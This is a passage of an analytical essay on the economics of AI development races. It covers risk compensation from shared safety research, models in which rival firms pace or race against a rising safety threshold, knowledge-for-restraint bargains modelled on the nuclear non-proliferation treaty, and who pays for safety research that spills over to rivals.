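With enmity at 0.6, both states deploy their most powerful versions at once in every row, so making those versions safer lowers the chance of disaster. With enmity at 0.3, both wait at first when the risk is 22%. At 18%, the leader deploys the weaker version while the laggard waits, and both switch to the most powerful version if the laggard catches up. At 16%, neither waits. A technique that lowered the risk from 22% to 16% would therefore quadruple the chance of disaster with enmity at 0.3 but reduce it with enmity at 0.6. Enmity is still harmful overall, since the chance of disaster in every row is at least as high at 0.6 as at 0.3.

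Under the break-even condition, a developer has most reason to share when enmity is low and b is therefore high. But that is also when the rival is most likely to have been holding back and could respond by going faster.

Stafford and colleagues say that sharing safety research isn't always harmful, but conclude that it would sometimes be better to delay sharing until the research can make powerful weapons substantially safer. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have refrained from fielding for fear of disastrous mistakes. Modest improvements in reliability might persuade governments to field them while large risks remain. Researchers could also work on the safety of a weaker version of a weapon, so that states choose it over a more powerful one.

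They found similar patterns with more than two states, with accidents that harm only the state responsible, and without a perfectly safe top level. So the result doesn't depend on any one of the original assumptions, but it does require states that are holding back and a choice between a few distinct options. It probably applies better to a decision about whether to release a particular model than to the many small decisions that set a company's pace.

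### How much would racing labs give back?

Gan quantifies partial compensation. His model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their compute among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Each lab chooses a fixed share for capability research, while safety research stays at 5%. Total compute doubles every six months.

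Danger comes both from using a powerful model, which adds hazard every month, and from training a stronger one, which adds hazard with every gain in capability. The two contribute equally at full speed. A lab that slows down reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to existing systems. Gan raises the safety yield, which is the knowledge added by a month of safety research, for every lab at once. This is roughly what would happen if all the labs shared a better way of doing safety research.

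| Safety yield | Chance of catastrophe at unchanged speed | Share of compute that racing labs put into capability research | Chance of catastrophe when labs choose their speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% |

Across these higher yields, racing faster cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. Labs keep most of the gain partly because compute has diminishing returns. With a 25% higher yield, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their compute but finish only about one month sooner. At double the yield, capability research reaches 95% of compute and can't grow further, because the other 5% goes to safety.

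A lower yield doesn't make the labs more careful. With a yield a quarter below the baseline, they put 95% of their compute into capability research and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. Waiting helps only if safety research is productive enough during that time, and otherwise it mostly adds months of exposure. In this model, good safety research gives labs a reason to hurry because the danger is lower, and a reason to wait because each extra month makes them safer. The two-developer model doesn't include the second reason.

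Gan assumed most of these inputs and fitted the rest to a scenario. The 18-month race and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from judgments in a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. He chose the safety yield so that the labs' chance of catastrophe fell to 40% after a 12-month pause. If the race lasted less than about 13 months, no strength of competition would make racing labs choose the 50% research share he assumed. The 26% to 34% range therefore describes one scenario and isn't a forecast.

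He also keeps safety research at a fixed share of compute, so a lab can't respond to a better technique by doing less safety research. A rival might speed up and also cut its own safety research.

If a rival restored a third of the hazard that a technique removed by moving faster, d would fall from 0.2 to about 0.13. For two evenly matched developers with b = 0, the largest loss worth accepting would fall from 9 percentage points to about 6, and that loss has to include whatever the rival gains from the extra speed. Sharing would still be worthwhile in many cases, but with less room for error.

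Some proposed rules would let labs turn a shared safety technique entirely into speed. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk that each leading company may take, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) explains that such a cap fixes the risk and lets the length of the delay vary. If labs take as much risk as the cap allows, a shared technique lets everyone finish sooner but makes nobody safer. That may be acceptable if the government chose the level of risk deliberately. If a rule fixes the completion date instead, a better technique lowers the risk.

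### Do people and AI developers behave this way?

Cars provide the longest record, and it suggests that over the long run drivers offset at most part of the safety gains by taking more risks. In the United States, the rate of car deaths fell by about 3% a year on average between 1920 and 2010, as roads and vehicles became safer. But Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, argue that most studies can't establish how drivers respond to safety features. Police reports cover only trips that ended in a crash, so they miss the accidents that a feature prevented. Controlled experiments remove the physical and financial risks that give drivers a reason to change their behaviour.

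Motor racing is closer to a technology race, because a slightly faster driver is much more likely to win. *notes on risk compensation* cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car series, and calls the evidence there for a large compensation effect especially strong. It suggests racing drivers have more to gain from extra speed than ordinary drivers or airline passengers. This fits the models, in which people's response depends on how much safety concerns are holding them back.

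*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind, and they also responded to their opponent's choice in the previous round. These results support the idea that competition leads people to take risks they might otherwise avoid. They are weaker evidence about how rivals would use a shared safety technique, because such a technique lowers the danger of going fast, whereas the players were responding to their position and their rival's behaviour.

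Companies' own behaviour is harder to interpret. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers released models in 2025 with extra protections, such as filters on questions about weapons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached dangerous levels of capability. Google DeepMind added protections to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model triggered an early warning for chemical and biological risk.

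If the companies would have held these models back without the safeguards, better safeguards led them to release more dangerous models, which is risk compensation. That may still have been worthwhile if the safeguards removed most of the danger. If the companies would have released the models anyway, the safeguards were a pure gain. Outsiders can't tell which is true from the releases alone. Car safety researchers have a similar problem, because they can't see how a driver would have behaved without a seat belt.

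Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a training method that uses people's ratings to make a model's answers more reliable. *notes on risk compensation* suggests the method may already have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise, but doesn't measure whether it did.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* gives a reason to expect that developers, at least those it calls reasonable, would turn only part of a shared technique's benefit into speed. If extra usefulness brings diminishing returns, a developer weighing it against safety becomes willing to give up more usefulness for safety as capabilities improve. A developer that gained speed from a shared technique might likewise give up some of that gain to be more cautious. But in a close race where the winner takes nearly everything, the returns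 to speed may not diminish until the race is over.

A commenter on the essay objected that compensation requires developers to be holding back a lot, which they aren't doing now. If companies are already going nearly as fast as they can, a shared technique makes them safer and has little effect on their speed. The essay's author agreed that there isn't much restraint now, but thought this could well change once a successful system offers enormous benefits and a failed one poses large risks. If it does, sharing would become riskier, because developers who were holding back for safety reasons could use a shared technique to speed up.

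The commenter also pointed out that much technical safety work helps people agree on how dangerous a system is, and that this agreement matters most if the least worried developer is the one that presses ahead. An evaluation that reveals a danger the system's developers had missed gives them a reason to slow down, so sharing it with a rival is less likely to backfire than sharing a technique that mainly reassures them.

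## Can shared knowledge help rivals slow down together?

In the two-developer model, each developer picks a speed once and cannot reward or punish the other. In a real race, developers choose again every month, and each can see at least part of what the other has done. This makes some agreements possible even without a court or government to enforce them.

In the example where swapping safety techniques raises both developers' payoffs from 0.225 to 0.335, each would do slightly better, at 0.340, by taking its rival's technique and keeping its own secret. If they face this choice repeatedly, each can threaten never to share again if it catches its rival withholding, a threat economists call a grim trigger. A developer that withholds then gains 0.005 in one round and loses 0.110 in every later round, so withholding is worthwhile only if it values the next round at less than about 4% of the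 current one.

But a race ends when somebody wins, and a developer has no reason to cooperate in a round that it knows is the last. The threat works only while the end is uncertain or far away.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing capability research so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about their own profits would slow down without a government making them.

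In their model, a firm's speed can be anything between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, which is between 0 and 1. A catastrophe can happen only while at least one firm is above the threshold, and it would end both firms' profits. Until then, firm 1 earns profit at the rate

exp(α·A1 − β·A2).

Here α measures how much a firm's own capability adds to its profit, and β how much its rival's capability reduces it. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance equally. They discount future profits at a rate r and ignore harm to anyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took that harm into account.

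They compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm moves at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, two firms that are level with each other and with the threshold both move at speed g, so they never face any danger. If one firm is behind, it races and the leader eventually waits for it. If the firms are level but slightly above the threshold, both pause until safety catches up.

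Suppose the danger per unit of time is the same, λ, at any distance above the threshold, and the firms start level and exactly on it. If both pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β). The total value to each firm, per unit of starting profit, is

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but the chance of losing everything reduces the value of future profits just as extra discounting would. The value becomes

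1/(r − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is worth at least as much to both firms when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth that the firms give up by moving at speed g instead of 1. The discount rate cancels out.

Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations use α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3 without naming a unit of time. If the unit is a decade, a firm's own progress at full speed adds about 20% a year to its profit, its rival's progress takes away about 10%, and the discount rate is 30% a year. With g = 0.5, pacing is worth more than racing if the danger above the threshold is at least 5% a year, but with g = 0.9, 1% a year is enough. At 3% a year, racing is worth 0.435 in both cases, while pacing is worth 0.400 when g is 0.5 and 0.476 when g is 0.9.

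### Why firms may race even when both would prefer to pace

In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy. When λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), pacing is an equilibrium as well as the better outcome for both firms. A firm that breaks away can't build a lead, because its rival notices and races too.

But racing can also be an equilibrium under the same conditions. Suppose firm 2 will race whatever happens, and firm 1 is slightly ahead. If firm 1 slows to the speed of the threshold, it avoids the danger until firm 2 catches up, but its own profit growth falls by (1 − g)α. This is more than (1 − g)(α − β) because firm 2 hasn't slowed and continues to reduce firm 1's profits. Slowing down alone is therefore worthwhile only if λ is above (1 − g)α, and racing remains an equilibrium up to that point.

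| Speed of safety progress (g) | Danger at which pacing can't last | Danger at which both pacing and racing are equilibria | Danger at which racing is no longer an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 5% a year | 5% to 10% a year | Above 10% a year |
| 0.9 | Below 1% a year | 1% to 2% a year | Above 2% a year |

The range in which both are equilibria is wide when profits depend mainly on being ahead of the rival. If β were 1.9 instead of 1, the range would run from 0.5% to 10% a year at g = 0.5. Both firms would then gain from slowing together at almost any level of danger, but neither would have more reason than before to slow down alone.

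In this range, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the danger grows with distance from the threshold and g is 0.5. The leader is on the threshold, and its lead equals a year of full-speed progress if the unit of time is a decade. Racing at once is worth 0.345 per unit of its current profit. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival then races on, and about 0.370 if both then pace.

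Whether the firms pause also depends on where they start. If capability is already far above the threshold, waiting for safety means giving up a lot of growth while both firms remain exposed to the danger, so even under the pacing strategy they race forever. With g = 0.9 and a constant danger of 3% a year, two level firms would pause only if safety could catch up within about ten months, but at 10% a year they would wait up to two and a half years.

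Cooperation between the firms doesn't guarantee safety either. For some parameter values, Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing while the other waits, and each earns more than it would by pacing. The firms must be patient enough, relative to how fast their profits grow, to wait their turn. They cross the threshold and accept a danger that pacing would have avoided entirely, and the threat of an all-out race again keeps each firm to the schedule.

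### Would shared safety techniques make pacing easier?

Faster safety progress (a higher g) favours pacing in this model. As the table shows, it lowers both the level of danger at which firms can pace together and the level at which racing stops being an equilibrium. This is because firms on the threshold can move as fast as safety does, so they gain less growth by racing when g is higher.

If sharing safety techniques raises g, it might help rivals slow down together. That is an interpretation of the model, not one of its results, because neither firm does any safety research and the threshold rises at a fixed speed g whatever they do. The model also has a single threshold for both firms, so it can't represent a secret technique that protects only its discoverer.

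The interpretation is reasonable if two firms that pool their findings learn faster than either would alone. A single technique may be closer to a one-off jump in the threshold, which could matter a great deal to firms that are slightly too far ahead of safety to wait for it. In the example with a ten-month limit, two firms 15 months ahead of safety would race forever. If a shared technique were worth six months of ordinary safety progress, pausing would become the better choice for both.

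Shared techniques would also be worth more to firms that expect to pace. With the numbers above, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the value of pacing by 19%. If the danger is constant above the threshold, raising g adds nothing to the value of racing, because racing firms are past the threshold from the start and face the same danger wherever the threshold is. A firm that expects an all-out race therefore has less reason to contribute to common safety knowledge, although it has more reason to if the danger grows with distance past the threshold.

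Pacing firms speed up when safety progresses faster, as in risk compensation. But they speed up only as much as the threshold does, so they remain out of danger.

Faster safety progress doesn't always rule out racing. If the danger is a constant 3% a year, racing stops being an equilibrium once g is above 0.85. Fudenberg and Koh get a different result when the danger starts at zero and rises in proportion to how far firms are ahead of the threshold. A faster-moving threshold then also makes racing less dangerous, since firms don't get as far ahead of it.

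With their illustrative values and a decade as the unit of time, racing stops being an equilibrium as g approaches 1 only if the annual danger rises by more than about four percentage points for each year of full-speed progress beyond the threshold. If it rises by less than two points, pacing is never an equilibrium. So whether better safety knowledge can end a race by itself depends on how suddenly the danger appears.

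### When firms can hide their progress

A firm can respond to its rival's speed only if it can observe that speed. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so their public products may be less capable than their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh model this by making each firm's capability visible only after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing in secret can continue for the whole lag before its rival reacts, and by then the rival can't close the gap.

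Pacing can survive a longer lag when the danger is higher. With g = 0.5 and the same illustrative values, the longest lag is about five months if the danger is 5.5% a year, two years if it is 7% and six years if it is 9%. At 10% or more, pacing survives any lag because a secret race is too dangerous to be worth winning. Firms that are only just willing to pace therefore most need to see each other's work.

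Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. For example, a firm could host an embedded evaluator, an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that works inside the company and tracks its research.

This looks like the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' result that teams take more risk once they know where everyone stands. But teams in that model choose their safety level only once, and they can use their positions to work out how much safety they can give up and still win. When firms can keep adjusting their speed, they can also use the information to punish a rival that races, which gives the rival a reason not to start.

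### Trading knowledge for restraint

A leader can also share knowledge in exchange for a rival's restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a laggard, which in return stops competing for the most powerful version of the technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't using it to build weapons.

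Their model has two states, and each decides in every period whether to pay for research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both. Every discovery brings immediate benefits. The states split the benefits of discoveries they both know, while the leader keeps the benefits of those only it knows. At some point a discovery will turn out to be transformative AI, but nobody knows in advance which one. The state that reaches it first gains in every later period, and the other loses.

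Without an agreement, the states race until one reaches the goal or falls so far behind that it gives up. Under the agreement, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it shares one older discovery with the laggard, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader withholds a discovery or the laggard does any research, the agreement ends and the race resumes.

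Both states can gain if only the leader experiments and it shares what it learns with the laggard. The leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first, and the laggard receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. On average, there are half as many failures, because the laggard uses only what the leader has already tested. Neither state knows which discovery will be the last, so neither can wait for the final round to cheat.

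Stafford and Trager model technology sharing, not safety research. The leader can share advice on operating a technology safely, but mostly shares useful capabilities. Stafford and Trager expect the agreement to reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, because one state has stopped competing, but neither state in their model can choose to invest in safety.

A pure safety technique is probably a poor thing to trade for restraint. The agreement depends on the leader being willing to stop sharing if the laggard starts competing again. But when hazards add up across developers, the leader often gains by giving a safety technique even to a rival that is racing. Withholding the technique would then hurt the leader too, so the laggard would have little reason to believe the threat. The most useful knowledge to trade is knowledge the leader would otherwise prefer to keep.

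### Why money may not work

Paying the laggard in money has a weakness, though it might seem simpler, because money doesn't help the laggard compete later. If the leader pays once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in every period, the laggard keeps falling further behind, and its threat to resume the race weakens. Eventually it is so far behind that it wouldn't race even without being paid, so the leader stops paying.

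The laggard can foresee this and does better by returning to the race shortly before the payments stop. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying even earlier. If both states reason backwards like this, they may never make the agreement.

Sharing knowledge avoids the problem because the laggard keeps pace with the leader. Even after many years, the laggard can still threaten to race, so the leader still has a reason to share. Stafford and Trager find that agreements to share technology succeed where payments fail mainly when discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably far off. When discoveries are slow, the laggard can expect payments to last for a long time, so payments can also work. For some parameter values, only payments work.

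### How large should the gap be?

Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries aren't worth much, a race is easiest to avoid if one side is hopelessly behind, because that side drops out with or without an agreement.

It stops being true when ordinary discoveries are valuable enough that the laggard would research even with no hope of winning. In one example, a period of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. If the laggard rediscovers something the leader already knows, it gains 0.45 in every later period, which is worth about 8.6 today at a discount factor of 0.95. A 40% chance of that is worth about 3.4. The research costs 1, plus an average loss of 0.25 from the failures it causes, so the laggard still gains by doing it.

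A leader that is far ahead would rather break the agreement, because such a laggard poses little threat to it. If it withholds one discovery, it keeps an extra 0.45 in every later period, which is again worth about 8.6. The laggard then returns to research, but its failures reduce the leader's payoff by only about 2.7 in total before the breakthrough is likely to arrive. When the gap is small, the leader also risks losing the breakthrough, and in this example winning is worth 5 more than losing in every later period.

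In this example, the laggard refuses to cooperate if it is one discovery behind, because its chance of winning is too good to give up. If the laggard is three or more discoveries behind, the leader refuses. Both agree only when the gap is two. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

High stakes can therefore make an agreement easier to reach. When the loss from coming second fell from 4 to 1, the laggard was willing to cooperate at any gap, but the leader wasn't willing at any gap. The leader had too little to lose from a race to give up its exclusive discoveries. But if ordinary discoveries are valuable enough, there is no gap at which both sides are willing to cooperate.

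A gap of two discoveries does not correspond to anything in the real world, and the exact figures depend on parameters Stafford and Trager chose. The more useful result is that a leader's willingness to bargain may not last. A leader that wants such an agreement may have to reach one while it still worries that its rival could catch up, and the rival has to be far enough behind to accept second place.

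### What if either side can cheat in secret?

Stafford and Trager tested the agreement under two kinds of secrecy. In one version, the laggard can do hidden research while still receiving the leader's discoveries. It can't openly use what it finds, and a failure would expose it. For some parameter values, hidden research is still tempting, so the leader won't share. If the breakthrough is probably far off, or if failures are likely or severe, the laggard prefers to receive knowledge without paying for research.

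In the other version, the laggard can't see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one discovery at fixed intervals. An honest leader can run out of discoveries to share after a period of bad luck, and the laggard can't distinguish this from cheating, so the agreement always has some chance of collapsing. It can still be worth making if discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent and each has only a small chance of being the breakthrough.

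In each version, one side cannot monitor the other at all, which makes these demanding tests. But Stafford and Trager didn't combine the versions, so the results don't show that an agreement could survive if both sides could cheat unseen.

They also give practical reasons to worry less about cheating. A large secret research programme requires hiring and equipment that outsiders would probably notice. The leader can hide a discovery only by not selling products based on it, and the laggard has already conceded the breakthrough. The point about products is weaker if a developer can use a hidden AI system to speed up its own research, because it could then benefit without releasing anything.

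### The nuclear bargain

The closest historical example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which Stafford and Trager treat as a bargain of the same type. In the early 1960s, US President John F. Kennedy warned that many more countries would have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine countries have them today, although about 40 could build them.

By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that a treaty should prohibit transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without such weapons. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Some of them, which US intelligence had judged capable of building a bomb within a decade, insisted on access to peaceful nuclear technology. The two superpowers began revising the draft in the second half of 1967, and the United Nations General Assembly approved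 the final version in June 1968.

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968) commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. The preamble extends the principle to technological by-products of developing nuclear explosives. In return, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let the IAEA check that they comply.

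Stafford and Trager see the Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. The superpowers made concessions because several countries were close enough to building a bomb to be a real threat. Most other countries were so far from building one that help with nuclear energy was worth more to them than a weapons programme. A shared interest in avoiding accidents also supported the bargain, and the IAEA has increasingly advised countries on the safety and security of their nuclear plants.

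The historian Dane Swango disputes this reading. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it wasn't committing to help states that gave up nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the countries that had to give something up, whatever American officials intended. They also cite the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join after India's nuclear explosion in 1974, when most major suppliers began to require recipients to join non-proliferation agreements.

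A more serious objection is that civilian aid spreads knowledge needed for weapons, since much of what engineers learn by running a nuclear energy programme is also useful for building a bomb. Stafford and Trager cite studies by Matthew Kroenig, by Matthew Fuhrmann, and by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, which found that states receiving nuclear assistance were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. But Fuhrmann's study also found that states that join the treaty are less likely to start a weapons programme.

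Neither finding settles whether the bargain worked, because governments that already want a bomb have a reason to seek civilian aid, and governments that don't want one give up little by signing. Some countries also stayed out of the arms race because a nuclear-armed ally protected them. The fairest reading is probably that aid made weapons easier to build while its conditions made some governments less willing to build them, and that the balance varied by country.

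A similar agreement on AI would face a harder version of this problem. Civilian nuclear programmes use reactors and nuclear material that inspectors can visit and count, and a state needs additional facilities or material to make a weapon. In Stafford and Trager's model of AI, the shared discoveries are earlier steps on the same path that leads to the breakthrough. A laggard that accepts them and later breaks the agreement starts from a much better position, which it would otherwise have needed its own research to reach. The agreement depends on this advantage, because without it the laggard would have no threat to make the leader keep to the agreement. But if the agreement fails, it could leave two strong competitors where there would have been one.

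## Who pays for safety research that everyone can use?

In the bargains described so far, a developer already has something to share. But somebody has to pay for the research first, and each developer may prefer to free ride on its rivals' results.

This free riding is less tempting because a catastrophe would harm every developer. In an ordinary market, a company usually loses when its research leaks to a competitor, but leaked safety research also protects the developer that paid for it.

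### How much research would two developers do?

In the two-developer model, suppose both speeds stay at 0.4, so that each developer contributes a hazard of h = 0.4 if nobody does any safety research. Developer 1 now does r1 units of research and developer 2 does r2. A fraction t of each developer's research, the spillover, reaches its rival. Developer 1's hazard becomes

h·exp(−(r1 + t·r2)),

and developer 2's is the same with r1 and r2 swapped. If t is 0, both keep everything secret. If t is 1, each learns everything the other finds.

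Each unit of research multiplies a developer's payoff by exp(−k), so k is roughly the share of its payoff that a unit costs. Since the total hazard also multiplies each payoff, a developer does best by minimising the total hazard plus k times its own research. An extra unit from developer 1 reduces the total hazard at a rate equal to its own hazard plus t times developer 2's. It stops when that rate has fallen to k. When both developers do this, each contributes a hazard of k/(1 + t), and the total is

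H = 2k/(1 + t).

The total hazard does not depend on the starting hazard h, because developers of a more dangerous technology do more research until they reach the same level. If they chose their research together, each would also count the benefit to the other, and the total hazard would be k/(1 + t), which is half as much at any level of spillover. The table uses k = 0.04, so h/k is 10.

| Spillover (t) | Research by each, chosen separately | Total hazard | Research by each, chosen together | Total hazard |
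|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.080 | 3.00 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.053 | 2.27 | 0.027 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.040 | 1.84 | 0.020 |

With full spillover, each developer free rides, cutting its research from 2.30 to 1.50 units. But each benefits from 3.00 units instead of 2.30, so the total hazard halves and the chance of catastrophe falls from 7.7% to 3.9%. If each developer suffered only from its own accidents, it would do research until its own hazard fell to k, whatever the spillover. Full spillover would then cut each developer's research to 1.15 units, saving both of them money but leaving the total hazard at 0.08.

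Developers still underinvest in safety research when they share it, leaving the total hazard at twice the level that would be best for them. But sharing helps them more than agreeing to do more research in secret. Each developer's payoff is 0.421 if they neither share nor coordinate, 0.426 if they only coordinate, 0.452 if they only share, and 0.455 if they do both.

The gap grows with the number of developers. With five, the total hazard is five times the level that would be best for them jointly, because each ignores the benefit to the other four. The gap is larger still if harm to everyone else counts. In the two-developer case, if society would lose 100 times as much as the developers combined, the best total hazard for society would be one hundredth of the developers' joint optimum. At full spillover, reaching it would take about 4.1 units of research from each developer, nearly three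 times what they would choose to do.

These figures assume that neither developer speeds up as it becomes safer and that sharing doesn't change the odds of winning. If the developers do speed up and this cancels part of the safety gain, research is worth less to both and they will do less of it.

### Why ordinary competitors behave differently

The standard analysis of research spillovers comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two companies first choose how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research lowers a company's own production cost and, to a lesser degree set by the spillover β, its rival's. Before research costs, each company's profit is proportional to the square of

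(a − A) + (2 − β)·x + (2β − 1)·y,

where x is its own research, y is its rival's, and a − A is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the initial production cost.

The rival's research hurts the company on balance when β is below 0.5. The company learns something from it, but loses more because its rival can now sell more cheaply. Companies that agree on their research budgets therefore spend less when spillovers are small, because each stops trying to take the other's customers. When β is above 0.5, each company's research helps the other on balance, so cooperation raises spending.

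How much cooperation changes research depends on b, which measures how fast the price falls as sales grow, and γ, which measures how fast research costs rise. If b times γ is 2, cooperating companies do 56% less research than competing ones when there is no spillover, and 2.8 times as much when there is full spillover. Without cooperation, going from no spillover to full spillover halves each company's research but doesn't change its production costs.

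In the hazard example, by contrast, developers that decide together how much research to do will do more than those that decide separately. This holds at every level of spillover, including zero, because a safer rival is never bad for them. But it applies only to research that prevents a shared catastrophe. Safety research that wins customers works like any other product improvement, so an agreement between companies could reduce it.

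d'Aspremont and Jacquemin also compared cooperation in research alone with cooperation in both research and production. With large spillovers, companies that cooperate in both do the most research but produce the least. Companies that pool only their research also do more of it than competitors would, and they produce more. The comparison supports letting rivals run joint research while they keep competing for customers, as American, European and Japanese computing programmes of the 1980s did, though d'Aspremont and Jacquemin warn that their model ignores many features of real research.

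Later work modeled companies that run joint and private projects at the same time. In *The Allocation of Resources to Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D*, information shared between partners improves both kinds of project, so doing more of one encourages companies to do more of the other. With two companies, joint projects make up 20% to 80% of all research, and their share rises as spillovers increase.

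### One good discovery, many careful users

The hazard example with full spillover assumes that safety knowledge is the sum of everyone's research, so a unit of research has the same value whoever does it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that economists had usually assumed this about public goods and that other rules matter in practice. Under a weakest-link rule, everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes, as with a sea wall that is only as good as its lowest stretch. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts.

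In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer argued that free riding should be lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule, and their experiments strongly confirmed this. A flood wall follows the weakest-link rule because it is only as good as its lowest stretch, so an owner who skimps on their section floods their own house. Under the best-shot rule, one success is enough for everyone, so each person hopes someone else will provide it.

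Discovery often follows the best-shot rule, so once one team has found a good training method, a weaker method from another team adds little. Suppose a technique would halve both developers' hazards in the starting case, raising each payoff from 0.225 to 0.335, and finding it would cost 0.05. Each developer should fund the research only if it expects its rival not to. If neither can tell what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each funds it with a probability of 55%. Nobody then finds the technique about 20% of the time, and both fund the same discovery about 30% of the time. Developers could avoid the duplication just by telling each other what they are working on.

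One developer with enough at stake may pay for all the research itself. Blomquist and colleagues apply the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a privileged group, whose members gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. They suggest a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards mainly in its own interest and still benefit everyone, but warn that powers acting separately could make the race worse. In the example, either developer would pay up to 0.11 alone, but no developer would pay for a technique whose benefits went mostly to the public.

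Using a technique is closer to the weakest-link rule. Suppose four developers each contribute a hazard of 0.02 and a fifth contributes 0.4, so the chance of catastrophe is 38%. If the four careful developers halve their hazards, it falls to 36%. If only the careless one does, it falls to 24%. The careful developers' efforts still reduce the risk, so this is a "weaker-link" good, which *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) places between a simple sum and Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule.

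A funder can back whichever team is most likely to make a discovery, but gets the full benefit only if the least careful developers use it. Much of the value of sharing comes from getting the discovery to those developers.

### Which safety research do AI companies neglect?

Some safety research pays for itself. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that companies have extensively refined reinforcement learning from human feedback and its successors, which remain central to the systems they sell. Building systems that are safe by design, or that come with mathematical guarantees, would probably require breakthroughs. Exploratory research of this kind is less likely to pay for itself, because it is expensive at the start and its results are mostly ideas that spread easily.

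A large upfront cost discourages research even when competitors can't use the results. Suppose that a line of research would cost $100 million and prevent $300 million of losses across an industry. A company with the whole market would pay for it. If five equal companies split the market, each would save only $60 million on its own products, so none would pay alone. When competitors can use the results, each company also has a reason to wait for another to do the research.

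Trout concludes that there is strong reason to suspect that companies do too little exploratory safety research. Trout infers this from the economics of the industry, without measuring how much research companies do or estimating how much would be enough. A company that takes seriously the risk of a catastrophe for everyone also has a motive to pay for this research that the $60 million figure leaves out.

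*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models the kind of safety that customers do pay for. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving unqualified legal advice about a cancellation. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, which helps every firm, and then bargains with each firm over the fee. Each firm can add training that helps only itself before they all compete for customers.

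Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the firms to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer product lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from the others. Suppose five firms sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and accident costs fall in inverse proportion to training. By Tsoy's formulas, each firm's system then gets about 1.9 times as much training as would maximise industry profit. Stronger competition can still reduce total safety training in some cases, because it leaves firms with less profit to protect.

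The provider, by contrast, may do too little, because it collects only part of what its training is worth to the firms that buy it. As a group, the firms would be willing to pay for more, but each bargains over its own fee, so they don't. If the provider and each firm have equal bargaining power, fees are flat subscriptions, and the provider's training transfers moderately well to the firms' tasks (a parameter of 0.5), the provider does a quarter of the training that would maximise industry profit. As long as the firms still train their own versions, they make up the difference, so customers get equally safe products at a higher cost.

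Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. The model also has a single provider, so it can't show whether rivals would share their methods. It does suggest that outside money is least needed for research on frequent, visible mistakes that customers already pay to avoid.

### Do grants add research or replace it?

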